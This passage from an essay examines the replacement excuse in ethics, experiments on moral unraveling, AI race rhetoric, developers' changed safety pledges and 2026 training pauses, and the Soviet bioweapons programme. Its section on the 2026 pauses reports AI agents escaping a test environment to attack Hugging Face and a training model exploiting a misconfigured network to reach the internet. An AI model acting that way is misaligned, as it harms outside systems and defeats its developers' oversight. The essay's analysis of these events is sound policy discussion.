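Sometimes someone else would certainly do equal harm just as soon, regardless of what one does. Philosophers still disagree about whether this makes the act acceptable.

Williams objected that utilitarians treat George as just one cause among many, who must give up his convictions whenever doing so would produce the best result given other people's plans. Williams thought that each person has a special responsibility for his own actions, and that a person's deepest commitments are part of who he is. He therefore saw it as an attack on George's integrity to expect him to work on weapons because another chemist is willing to.

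This reply is less convincing when the replacement would do more harm. If the keener chemist's weapons kill more people, George has kept his integrity by letting more people die. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover was wary of refusals that mainly protect a person's own record. But if the other chemist would do exactly the same work, George's refusal harms nobody outside his family, and this criticism is much weaker.

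Another reply is that people who take part are complicit even if someone else would have taken their place. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide Enron's losses, said in an interview that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to defending a murder by saying that someone else would have committed it. German doctors who had selected prisoners for death at Auschwitz told the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton that the "horrible machinery would go on" without them. They may well have been right, but few people would think that cleared them.

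In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people can be accountable for a harm even if their own part made no difference to it. So many aircraft bombed Dresden in 1945 that no single crew member affected the outcome, but Kutz argued that each was accountable because he had intentionally done his part in what they did together. If people were responsible only for outcomes they changed, nobody would be responsible for the death of a prisoner shot by eight soldiers when any one of the bullets would have killed him. Falk and colleagues note that members of firing squads often receive their guns at random, one of them loaded with a blank, so each can doubt that he killed anyone.

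In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Glover considered harm that people cause together. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Each can now say that no villager would notice what he took, although he has eaten a hundred beans as before and the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that a very small harm counts as a fraction of the total harm. This answers a bandit who says his share is too small to matter, but not one who says another bandit would have taken the same bean.

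Derek Parfit addressed that claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, since the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit thought an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The two AI companies are in a similar position if both release their models on the same day.

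Parfit's reply works well against people who could all have refused. It is less useful to a company that has tried and failed to persuade its competitor, because the company's refusal alone will not protect the hospitals. Such a company would need another reason to keep the pledge, such as having promised to.

### Experiments in groups of eight

Falk and colleagues tested whether people are more willing to cause harm when they expect others to cause it anyway. In their main experiment, in Bonn, 124 people each decided alone whether to receive €10 and have the researchers gas a mouse, or receive nothing and let it live for about two more years. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice died. Members chose at the same time without knowing what the others would do.

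Economists call a person "pivotal" if his own choice decides the outcome. Here a group member is pivotal only if the other seven all refuse. Let *p* be the probability of that, and let *c* be how bad he thinks the deaths are, measured so that €10 is worth 1. Taking the money gives him 1 − *c*. If he refuses, the mice still die with probability 1 − *p*, so refusing gives him −(1 − *p*)*c* on average. Someone who cares only about results therefore takes the money when *c* is no more than 1/*p*.

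Suppose that each of the other seven has a 90% chance of refusing. Then *p* is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and he will take €10 even if he would have given up €20 to save the mice. If other members reason this way too, fewer of them will refuse. If each member's chance of refusing falls to 70%, *p* is about 0.08, and he will take the money even if he would have given up €120 to save the mice. Falk and colleagues call this "moral unraveling". They don't expect everyone to end up taking the money, because some people refuse whatever others do.

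Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The evidence that grouping had an effect is moderate, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if it had none. Every group lost all its mice, mostly because of the rule that a group lost them all if even one member took the money. Even if people in groups had behaved exactly like those who decided alone, all eight members of a group would have refused less than 1% of the time.

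The mice were healthy animals that laboratories had bred but could not use, and all of them would have died without the experiment. The participants learned this only afterwards, so none of them could use it as an excuse.

People who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often, with a correlation of −0.54. But the researchers asked about this just after the choice, so some participants may have adjusted their answers to excuse themselves. To check for this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to predict results in a second experiment, and their average estimate was close to the participants'. The check doesn't rule out bias, because participants who took the money could have lowered their estimates while those who refused raised theirs, leaving the average unchanged. Still, nearly everyone overestimated their own influence, and people looking for an excuse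 would be expected to underestimate it.

In the second experiment, participants chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole donation of €120, 58.3% did. The researchers then told group members that their donation had been destroyed, as it had in every group, and unexpectedly repeated the choice. The selfish share rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people who decided alone.

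Another 240 people took turns, and each could see what earlier members of their group had chosen. Overall, 72.1% kept the money. Once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95% of the people who came later kept theirs, but this was hardly an excuse, because they knew that refusing would achieve nothing. The choices of the people who went first are more informative. In the first round, 43.3% of them kept the money, about the same as among people who decided alone. In the second round, 76.7% did. By then, half of those who went first had refused once and learned that someone later in the group had destroyed the donation anyway.

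Some people refused even when they thought refusing would change nothing. In the simultaneous charity groups, 17 participants saw no chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, and three of them still gave up the money. Falk and colleagues estimated from the mouse experiment that about 14% of participants would refuse whatever they expected others to do. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people's values vary, but it suggests that only a minority act on the replies about integrity and complicity when money is at stake.

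### Markets in which anyone can step in

*Morals and Markets* (2013), an earlier and more famous experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, compared people who decided alone whether to kill a mouse for money with buyers and sellers who bargained over trades that killed one. Ziegler and colleagues report that 45.9% of people were willing to kill a mouse for €10 when they decided alone, and 75.9% were willing in the market.

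Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result but disputed its cause. The people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had repeated opportunities to trade, and the researchers concluded from additional experiments that this repetition caused the difference. The market was also a poor test of the replacement argument. Each trader could make only one trade, so a buyer or seller who stayed out could reduce the number of mice that died.

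Ziegler and colleagues designed markets that dealt with both problems. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version, each trader could make only one trade. In another, each could make up to three, but the market was also three times larger, so a trader who stayed out still prevented some trades. In the last version, any trader could make all fifteen trades in the market, so the others could fully replace anyone who stayed out. People in a separate group made as many decisions as the traders, but alone.

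People in the market with single trades behaved worse than people who decided alone, even over the same number of periods. Over four periods, 89.0% of the traders cancelled a donation at least once for its own value or less, compared with 59.3% of the people who decided alone. The biggest change came when traders were completely replaceable. The last trades in each market offered very small gains, as little as €0.20 for the buyer and seller to share. Only 16% of participants tried to make such trades when they were limited to one trade, and 32% when they were limited to three. When anyone could make every trade, 83% tried.

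The high volume of trade doesn't seem to depend on unscrupulous people taking over the market. A few greedy traders could have produced a high volume on their own by taking every opportunity that others left, but 83% is far more than a few. The researchers also formed groups of people with similar, middling concern for the donations, and these groups traded just as much.

Another experiment gives better evidence that expectations affect behaviour. Before one trade, the researchers told some participants about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point, and told others about a session in which nobody had been. The first group was more active. Because the researchers supplied the information before the choice, the participants' own trading can't have produced the difference in expectations. But the information may have influenced them in two ways, by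 suggesting that others would make the trade anyway and that many people found it acceptable.

Total harm can also increase without anyone using the excuse, because one person takes up an opportunity that another declined. In research on carbon pricing, Holzmann (2026) found an increase in harm to others that was more consistent with actual replacement than with beliefs about being replaced. An experimenter who measures only total harm could mistake actual replacement for use of the excuse.

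### Whether a clear norm weakens the excuse

If people use the replacement argument to get around a rule they accept, a clearer rule might make the argument harder to use. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* studied this in a series of experiments. According to the 2017 version, participants were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could do so if they didn't, but they did not use this excuse if a social norm classified the selfish act as immoral. In the published article, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) concluded more cautiously that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

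The results from the vaccine markets fit the earlier wording less well. When Ziegler and colleagues asked about taking €1 instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF, 841 of 1,022 participants called it socially inappropriate. Participants also judged trading about equally inappropriate in all the markets, including the one where almost everyone traded. So people broke a norm they still held, much as Sykes and Matza would expect, although the researchers did not measure whether participants felt excused.

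The norms may have differed in strength. A rule that merely seems sensible is easier to ignore than one people would be ashamed to break, and a trader who cancels one more vaccine donation after a dozen others may not feel he is doing anything new. The traders also hadn't promised anyone that they would stay out of the market, whereas a company that has signed a pledge has made a promise, and its competitor may be watching.

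### Competition and behaviour in 45 experiments

People often use the replacement argument about competitors, which raises the question of whether competition makes people behave worse in general. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams independently design online experiments to answer this question, each comparing a competitive condition with one without competition. Twenty-three experiments measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured gifts to charity or generosity to other participants. The 18,123 participants were randomly divided among the experiments.

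On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each condition, the person in the competitive condition would behave worse about 52 times in 100. By a common conversion, the effect of the groups in the mouse experiment was about three times as large.

The results of the 45 experiments also varied more than chance can explain. The true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. The teams had rated one another's designs before any data came in, but the ratings did not explain which designs showed harmful effects.

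The small average does not contradict the experiments on replacement, because competition differs from replacement. If two people compete for a prize by solving puzzles, each can decide whether to cheat, and one person's honesty doesn't cause the other to cheat in his place. Competition supports the replacement argument only when a rival can take up the same harmful opportunity. But the variation is a good reason not to rely on any single design, including those with mice and vaccines. Two teams testing the replacement argument could get quite different results because one used a market and the other a vote. Ziegler and colleagues mention a voting experiment that found only mixed evidence that people behave worse when their own vote is less likely to matter.

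## What AI companies have said about racing, and what they have done

In the hospital example, each company kept or broke its pledge depending on what it expected the other to do. Real AI developers also have expectations about their rivals, and many people describe them in terms of a race. In this race narrative, AI development is a contest that rivals will not quit and one's own side must not lose. Anyone who believes it already accepts half of the replacement argument, that somebody else will build whatever they refuse to build. Some companies have cited competition when they changed their promises about AI. In 2026, though, two of the leading developers temporarily slowed down.

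### The case for racing

In the United States, the race narrative is government policy. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two law professors who reject the narrative, collects statements from people who accept it. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and set global dominance as the goal. Vice President Vance worried that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI from China. Politicians in both parties hold this view. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

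Vance's warning depends on two claims. The first is that China will keep going whatever America does, so an American pause would only change who gets the most powerful systems first. The second is that whoever gets them first will have power over everyone else. America could pause without falling behind if China would pause too. And if a lead brought no lasting power, a pause might cost American companies money but wouldn't leave anyone enslaved.

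Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also weighed the danger from AI itself. He called military AI a race in which speed wins, and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. In Scott and Lyman's terms, this was a justification.

Some company leaders rely more on the idea that AI is coming anyway. Elon Musk once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and later started an AI company. In June 2025 he said that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes these remarks. Unlike George's colleague, who claimed that the next chemist would be worse, Musk did not claim here that others would do worse. He added that even if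 AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it, which is a reason to take part whatever his rivals do.

The best argument for racing is probably that AI may soon be able to improve itself. A developer with a small lead could then use its model to build a better one, and use that to build the next. If each model took less time to build than the last, a rival that started a few months late might never catch up.

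### Whether hurrying pays when rivals hurry

Katja Grace, who writes for the AI Impacts blog, agrees that many people are trying to build AI very fast. But in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast may be a mistake for each of them, even if they care only about themselves. She imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so they win nothing by playing chess.

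The difference is easier to see with invented numbers. Two companies are developing similar models, and each can either hurry or be careful. Finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second 20, so if both go at the same speed, each can expect 60. A company that hurries while the other is careful always finishes first. But each company that hurries adds to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. The table gives one company's expected results if this added risk lowers both companies' expected results by 20 for each company that hurries, and if it lowers them by 60.

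| Average cost of the added risk | What the company does | Its result if the rival is careful | Its result if the rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Is careful | 60 | 0 |
| 20 | Hurries | 80 | 20 |
| 60 | Is careful | 60 | −40 |
| 60 | Hurries | 40 | −60 |

A company gains an advantage of 40 from hurrying. If the cost is lower than that, say 20, the company does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, and the race is real. If the cost is higher, say 60, it does better by being careful, again whatever its rival does. Watching the rival doesn't help the company decide, because a rival can hurry in either case, and when the cost is 60 it would be foolish to copy that mistake.

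Grace is concerned about two things that people justify by saying they must win. They move fast even when it does great harm to others, and they give up on persuading rivals to slow down because they assume nothing could stop them. She points out that both justifications require the incentives to be those of a race, not just that people are racing.

The second justification is weak even in a real race. If a disaster means an average loss of 20 for each company, two companies that hurry get 20 each, while two careful companies would get 60 each. Both would gain from an agreement to be careful, if each could check that the other was keeping it. These figures also leave out harm to the public, which might be much larger than the companies' losses, so hurrying can be a good decision for a company even when it is terrible for the people who live nearby.

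Grace compares AI developers to cities that are each rushing to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Grace does not try to settle how large the risk is, so a developer who is confident about the treasure can accept her whole argument and keep building AI. He could also say that his AI is safer than his rival's and that the rival will stop if he gets there first. Like George's colleague, he would then need evidence about what the rival would really do.

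### Whether anyone can win

Arbel and Tokson object that an AI race has no finish line, unlike the space race, which a country could win by putting a flag on the Moon. A country that leads in AI this year has to compete again next year. They argue that it could win for good only by using its advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They think officials who want that should say so openly.

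They also doubt that a lead would last, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason through a problem before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but its rivals could now see that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose.

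If knowledge spreads this easily, the replacement argument is weaker for a leading company than for the companies behind it. A follower can say with some reason that its restraint will change little. But a leader that holds back a new kind of model may also delay the rivals who would have copied it. If it releases the model instead, it can easily mistake their later releases for proof that they would have built such models anyway, as in the hospital example.

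Some technical leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson explain that these leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that people learn on the job, whereas AI methods spread through papers and researchers who change employers. They also point out that new technologies usually bring diminishing returns and that chips and electricity would limit how fast an AI could improve itself. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be permanent, but someone who sees even a modest chance of that may still want to be ahead.

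The point about the finish line also applies better to countries than to companies. America could fall behind for a year and keep competing, but a company that does so may lose its customers and investors and have to close. Its managers can therefore have a real reason to hurry, even in a contest that nobody can win.

Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can help create one. When one country speeds up its AI work to protect itself, the other may take this as preparation for an attack and speed up too. Each can then cite the other's spending as proof that the race was real all along. The hospital example described the same self-fulfilling cycle between companies.

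### How the argument became familiar

Companies and investors were using the race narrative against regulation before Donald Trump returned to office. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece from that period in Responsible Statecraft, reports that the investor Marc Andreessen said policymakers in Washington who favoured regulating AI changed their position once he brought up China. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI, said that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". According to the piece, Meta funded a group that paid for advertisements describing AI regulation as "pro-China legislation".

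The argument continued in Congress in May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing and said that America would beat China by out-innovating it and that European-style regulation would get in the way. The head of a technology trade association made a similar case for a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

People who argue against a proposed rule are not excusing a violation, and they may be right that the rule is a bad one. But when they persuade others, they also make the race easier to use as an excuse, because an excuse works only if listeners already accept it. By 2026, an engineer who cited the race would hardly need to explain it, since he would be repeating what senators and the vice-president had said in public.

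### Promises that companies changed in public

Google's 2018 AI Principles listed uses that the company would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. It announced the new ones in *Responsible AI*, a long post about its safety work that does not mention weapons. "There's a global competition taking place for AI leadership," Google wrote, adding that democracies should lead. It presented the new principles "with that backdrop". Google now promises to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each project substantially outweigh the risks.

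Google also gave reasons unrelated to rivals. It said AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and governments and international bodies had published their own principles. It never explained how global competition led it to drop the restriction on weapons. A reader could supply the argument that other countries will build AI weapons, so democracies need companies willing to build them too, but Google did not make that argument. A year later, Google (2026) said the update reflected its latest understanding of the opportunities and risks.

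One of Google's new tests resembles the replacement argument. The company will consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on widely available technology. If a customer can easily get the same tool elsewhere, Google prevents less by refusing. Google may have had another reason for the test, such as assessing how closely its own engineers would be involved.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In April 2025 OpenAI added a section to the framework on what it would do if another developer produced such a model without comparable safeguards, and announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

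The section allows OpenAI to adjust its own safeguards only under strict conditions. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. "To avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

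OpenAI's clause is a more careful version of the replacement argument than most people use. The team with the hospital pledge relied on a forecast of what its competitor would do. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the team would have to wait until the competitor had acted, check the facts and tell the public what it was doing. It would also have to show that its own release added little harm, which it could do in the case where criminals need only one such model.

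The clause still has weaknesses. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. The least careful developer also determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. If that developer released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI and every other company with a similar clause could lower theirs to a level only slightly better, as long as they thought the extra risk was small, and each could truthfully say that it was not the worst.

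Under another part of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. That part does not include the special conditions on adjusting safeguards, although OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning about major releases. So a rival's conduct could influence a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

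In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI said the earlier framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it promised to revise that earlier framework to cover training as well as release, so the clause on rivals may change too.

Anthropic also withdrew a promise. In February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

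Unlike the violations in earlier sections, the companies made these changes openly, so outsiders can compare the old text with the new one and object. A company can usually withdraw a voluntary pledge, even if people who relied on it feel betrayed. If Google had kept its list and secretly worked on a weapon, the engineers involved would have needed to excuse breaking a rule they still accepted, but they had no such need once Google had dropped the list.

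OpenAI's clause is different again, because the company wrote the exception before it needed one. An exception with written conditions is also harder than a vague one to stretch in the way Sykes and Matza described. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of a rumour about a rival, anyone could point to the words "rigorously confirm" in the clause.

How a company treats its voluntary promises is weak evidence of whether it would break a binding rule. When competition gets harder, the company can change a voluntary promise itself, but under a treaty or a statute its managers would have to obey the rule, persuade a government to change it, or find a reason why it did not apply to them.

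### The pauses of 2026

If rivals really left a company no choice, no leading developer would stop on its own. In 2026 OpenAI did so more than once.

The first pauses followed an attack in July, when OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI had also found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have Critical abilities in computer security. It stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays",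 and estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that none of this was a complete stop. OpenAI preferred the word "pacing", which can mean a delay of any length.

In a further incident on 20 September, a model in training used a badly configured part of OpenAI's network to get limited internet access. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's disclosures. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

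OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the whole industry to slow down. In July he signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, and in a September essay he wrote that he worried nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards.

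Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. If that is accurate, the delay is in one respect better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses, because no accident had forced Anthropic to act. It also shows how little one can infer from a withdrawn promise, since Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause a few months earlier.

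The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said it had to decide on its pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If an OpenAI manager says next year that the company cannot stop for two weeks, they will have to explain why it could in 2026.

OpenAI's two training pauses don't show that competition has little effect. They lasted less than four weeks in total, and a short delay is less risky for a company near the front than for one that is struggling. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since its agents had just attacked another company and might do so again. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long it would have paused if it had expected a rival to overtake it in the meantime.

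### Competition as a reason for common rules

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a company be careful without falling behind competitors.

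Altman and Brockman held much the same belief as Senator Cruz, that a company that slows down on its own will fall behind. Cruz concluded that America should avoid heavy regulation, while Altman and Brockman concluded that all developers should accept the same limits. They differed partly because they had different rivals in mind. A rule for American companies would hold back OpenAI's American competitors but not its Chinese ones, unless China adopted a similar rule. Someone who believes there is a race can therefore want a strict agreement, as long as it also holds back the competitor he is worried about.

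The two men also wrote that they wanted many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment.

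Their proposal lacks details that an agreement would need most, including who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so rivals and other outsiders cannot verify them.

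A leading company may also support common limits because they stop others from catching up. The limits may still be a good idea, but that possible motive is a reason to look at what OpenAI accepts for itself. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for laboratories to act jointly and for governments to change their incentives. OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning. It expects this work to slow its own releases. A company that wanted only to slow its rivals would have less reason to propose that, though OpenAI could also be preparing for rules it expected to face anyway.

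### What public statements cannot show about motives

When a company says it changed a promise because of competition, it may be giving its real reason, or it may have picked the most respectable of several. Arbel and Tokson write that trying to win an AI race harms safety either by putting real pressure on laboratories or by giving those that neglect safety a "convenient alibi". They do not show which happened at any particular company, and the company's public statements could be the same in both cases.

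When a reason first appears is some evidence of whether it motivated the work. AI engineers who have to explain why they do such dangerous work often answer that China will do it first, according to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The website objects that people did not say this when OpenAI began, and that anyone who sincerely feared both the danger and China getting there first would at least suggest a treaty. It offers a guess that the answer is popular because it sounds like it could justify the work, whether or not it is why anyone started.

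The objection about timing has some merit, but people can also gain a new reason when the facts change. Chinese AI companies are much stronger competitors now than in 2015, so an engineer who joined out of curiosity might sincerely stay because of China. The objection about treaties is better because it is about how people act on their belief. By late 2026 it applied less to OpenAI, whose leaders were asking for common limits.

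Researchers who work from public material have the same problem. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports. He argues that competition can weaken a company's ethical oversight even while its committees and policies stay in place, for example because faster releases leave reviewers too little time. This is plausible and resembles what Ashforth and Anand described. But the documents cannot show whether a manager who cut a review short was worried about a rival, wanted a bonus or thought the review was pointless.

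Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was in a good position to know what his team did and did not receive, but less able to know why his superiors had made those choices. His account may also be one-sided, since he resigned in protest.

The lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack may produce better evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead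 of safety. The state has not yet proved any of this.

OpenAI's spokesman said that California's lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This sounds like "everybody does it", and a researcher might record it as a neutralization. It could also be a fair point about an unsolved technical problem. Either way, he was responding to a lawsuit, speaking to a reporter four months after the attack, so his statement is not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI was thinking when the tests began.

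Learning that would require messages from before the decision. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organizations examine some of its models, code and internal documents, partly to meet a voluntary accord it signed at the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, which include checking whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch them. Their assignment is to study how models and safeguards behave, and it doesn't include finding out why a manager approved a risky test.

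Lawsuits can sometimes reveal what employees said to each other. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case, authors obtained internal messages in which Meta employees discussed using pirated books to train AI models. Such messages are useful because employees wrote them to colleagues while the matter was still undecided, not to explain themselves to the public. But they are hard to interpret, because employees may worry about an act that a court later allows. In 2025 the judge ruled, on the evidence before him, that training on those authors' books was fair use. Lawyers also select the messages that help their case, so they leave out those in which somebody proposed a shortcut, heard that a competitor was already taking it, and still decided against it.

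## How belief in a race could excuse breaking an AI agreement

A company's need for an excuse depends on what it has agreed to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its advanced models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is two pages long and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

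It would be hard to catch a company breaking this accord. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A manager who wants to skip a difficult test can choose an easier one and say the company has kept its word, so he hardly needs an excuse.

Some laws are stricter. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives a company two weeks to notify the European Commission once the training of a general-purpose model passes a set amount of computing, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules. But no treaty yet limits AI training in several countries and provides for inspections. Predictions of how companies would behave under such a treaty therefore have to rely on analogy, and the closest precedent comes from biological weapons.

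### A treaty that the Soviet Union broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had announced in November 1969 that it was ending its offensive programme, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years. But according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme a few months before signing the convention, at the end of 1971, and the programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities. Britain's draft of the convention had provided for inspections, but the Americans and Soviets took them out, so neither could visit the other's laboratories.

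Ken Alibek, a physician, joined the programme in 1975 and rose to first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian agency that did much of the work. He moved to the United States in 1992 and wrote a memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), with the journalist Stephen Handelman. He wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement" and thought the Americans had only hidden their programme better.

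They had some reasons to think so. An army medical unit had moved into Fort Detrick, the old centre of the American programme. The unit seemed to grow every year, and former weapons scientists worked there. Some American experts charged that the CIA still had biological weapons. The CIA denied it, but Alibek and his colleagues were not convinced, because they knew how their own intelligence agencies behaved. They also knew that Biopreparat was a weapons programme posing as a medical one, so they found it easy to suspect the same of Fort Detrick.

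The Soviet authorities told their scientists that the convention was only a screen for continued American work, according to a review of the memoir in The New York Review of Books. A young scientist therefore learned the excuse when he started the job, much as newcomers do in Ashforth and Anand's account of corruption. He could tell himself that everybody did such work or that his own was self-defence, and on either view the treaty didn't matter much.

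### What changed Alibek's mind

In December 1991, Alibek and twelve others visited four American sites. Before they left, an intelligence officer in Moscow had shown them satellite photographs of suspicious buildings, including what looked like a test chamber at Fort Detrick. The visitors insisted on seeing it. Inside they found a heap of greyish powder, which a colonel tasted and found to be road salt. At another laboratory on the site, they learned that the Americans had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet programme.

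At first, Alibek could still explain what he saw without giving up his belief that the Americans were making biological weapons. At Dugway, a testing ground in Utah, the doors creaked with rust and there were no animals, and on the plane afterwards he thought that the Americans were hiding the evidence better than he had expected. But his doubts grew. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, he picked a notebook off a dusty floor and saw that its entries were from 1973. In a building where workers had once filled small bombs with germs, biologists were now grafting bird skin onto mice. The Soviet scientists talked with them for hours, and by then Alibek was convinced that the Americans had stopped. One of the officers still had doubts, and the next day he shouted for the bus to stop and climbed a water tower to check that it really was a water tower.

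In a Frontline interview, *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, Alibek said he also changed his mind because Soviet intelligence had no information about any other sites, which made the empty buildings more significant to him.

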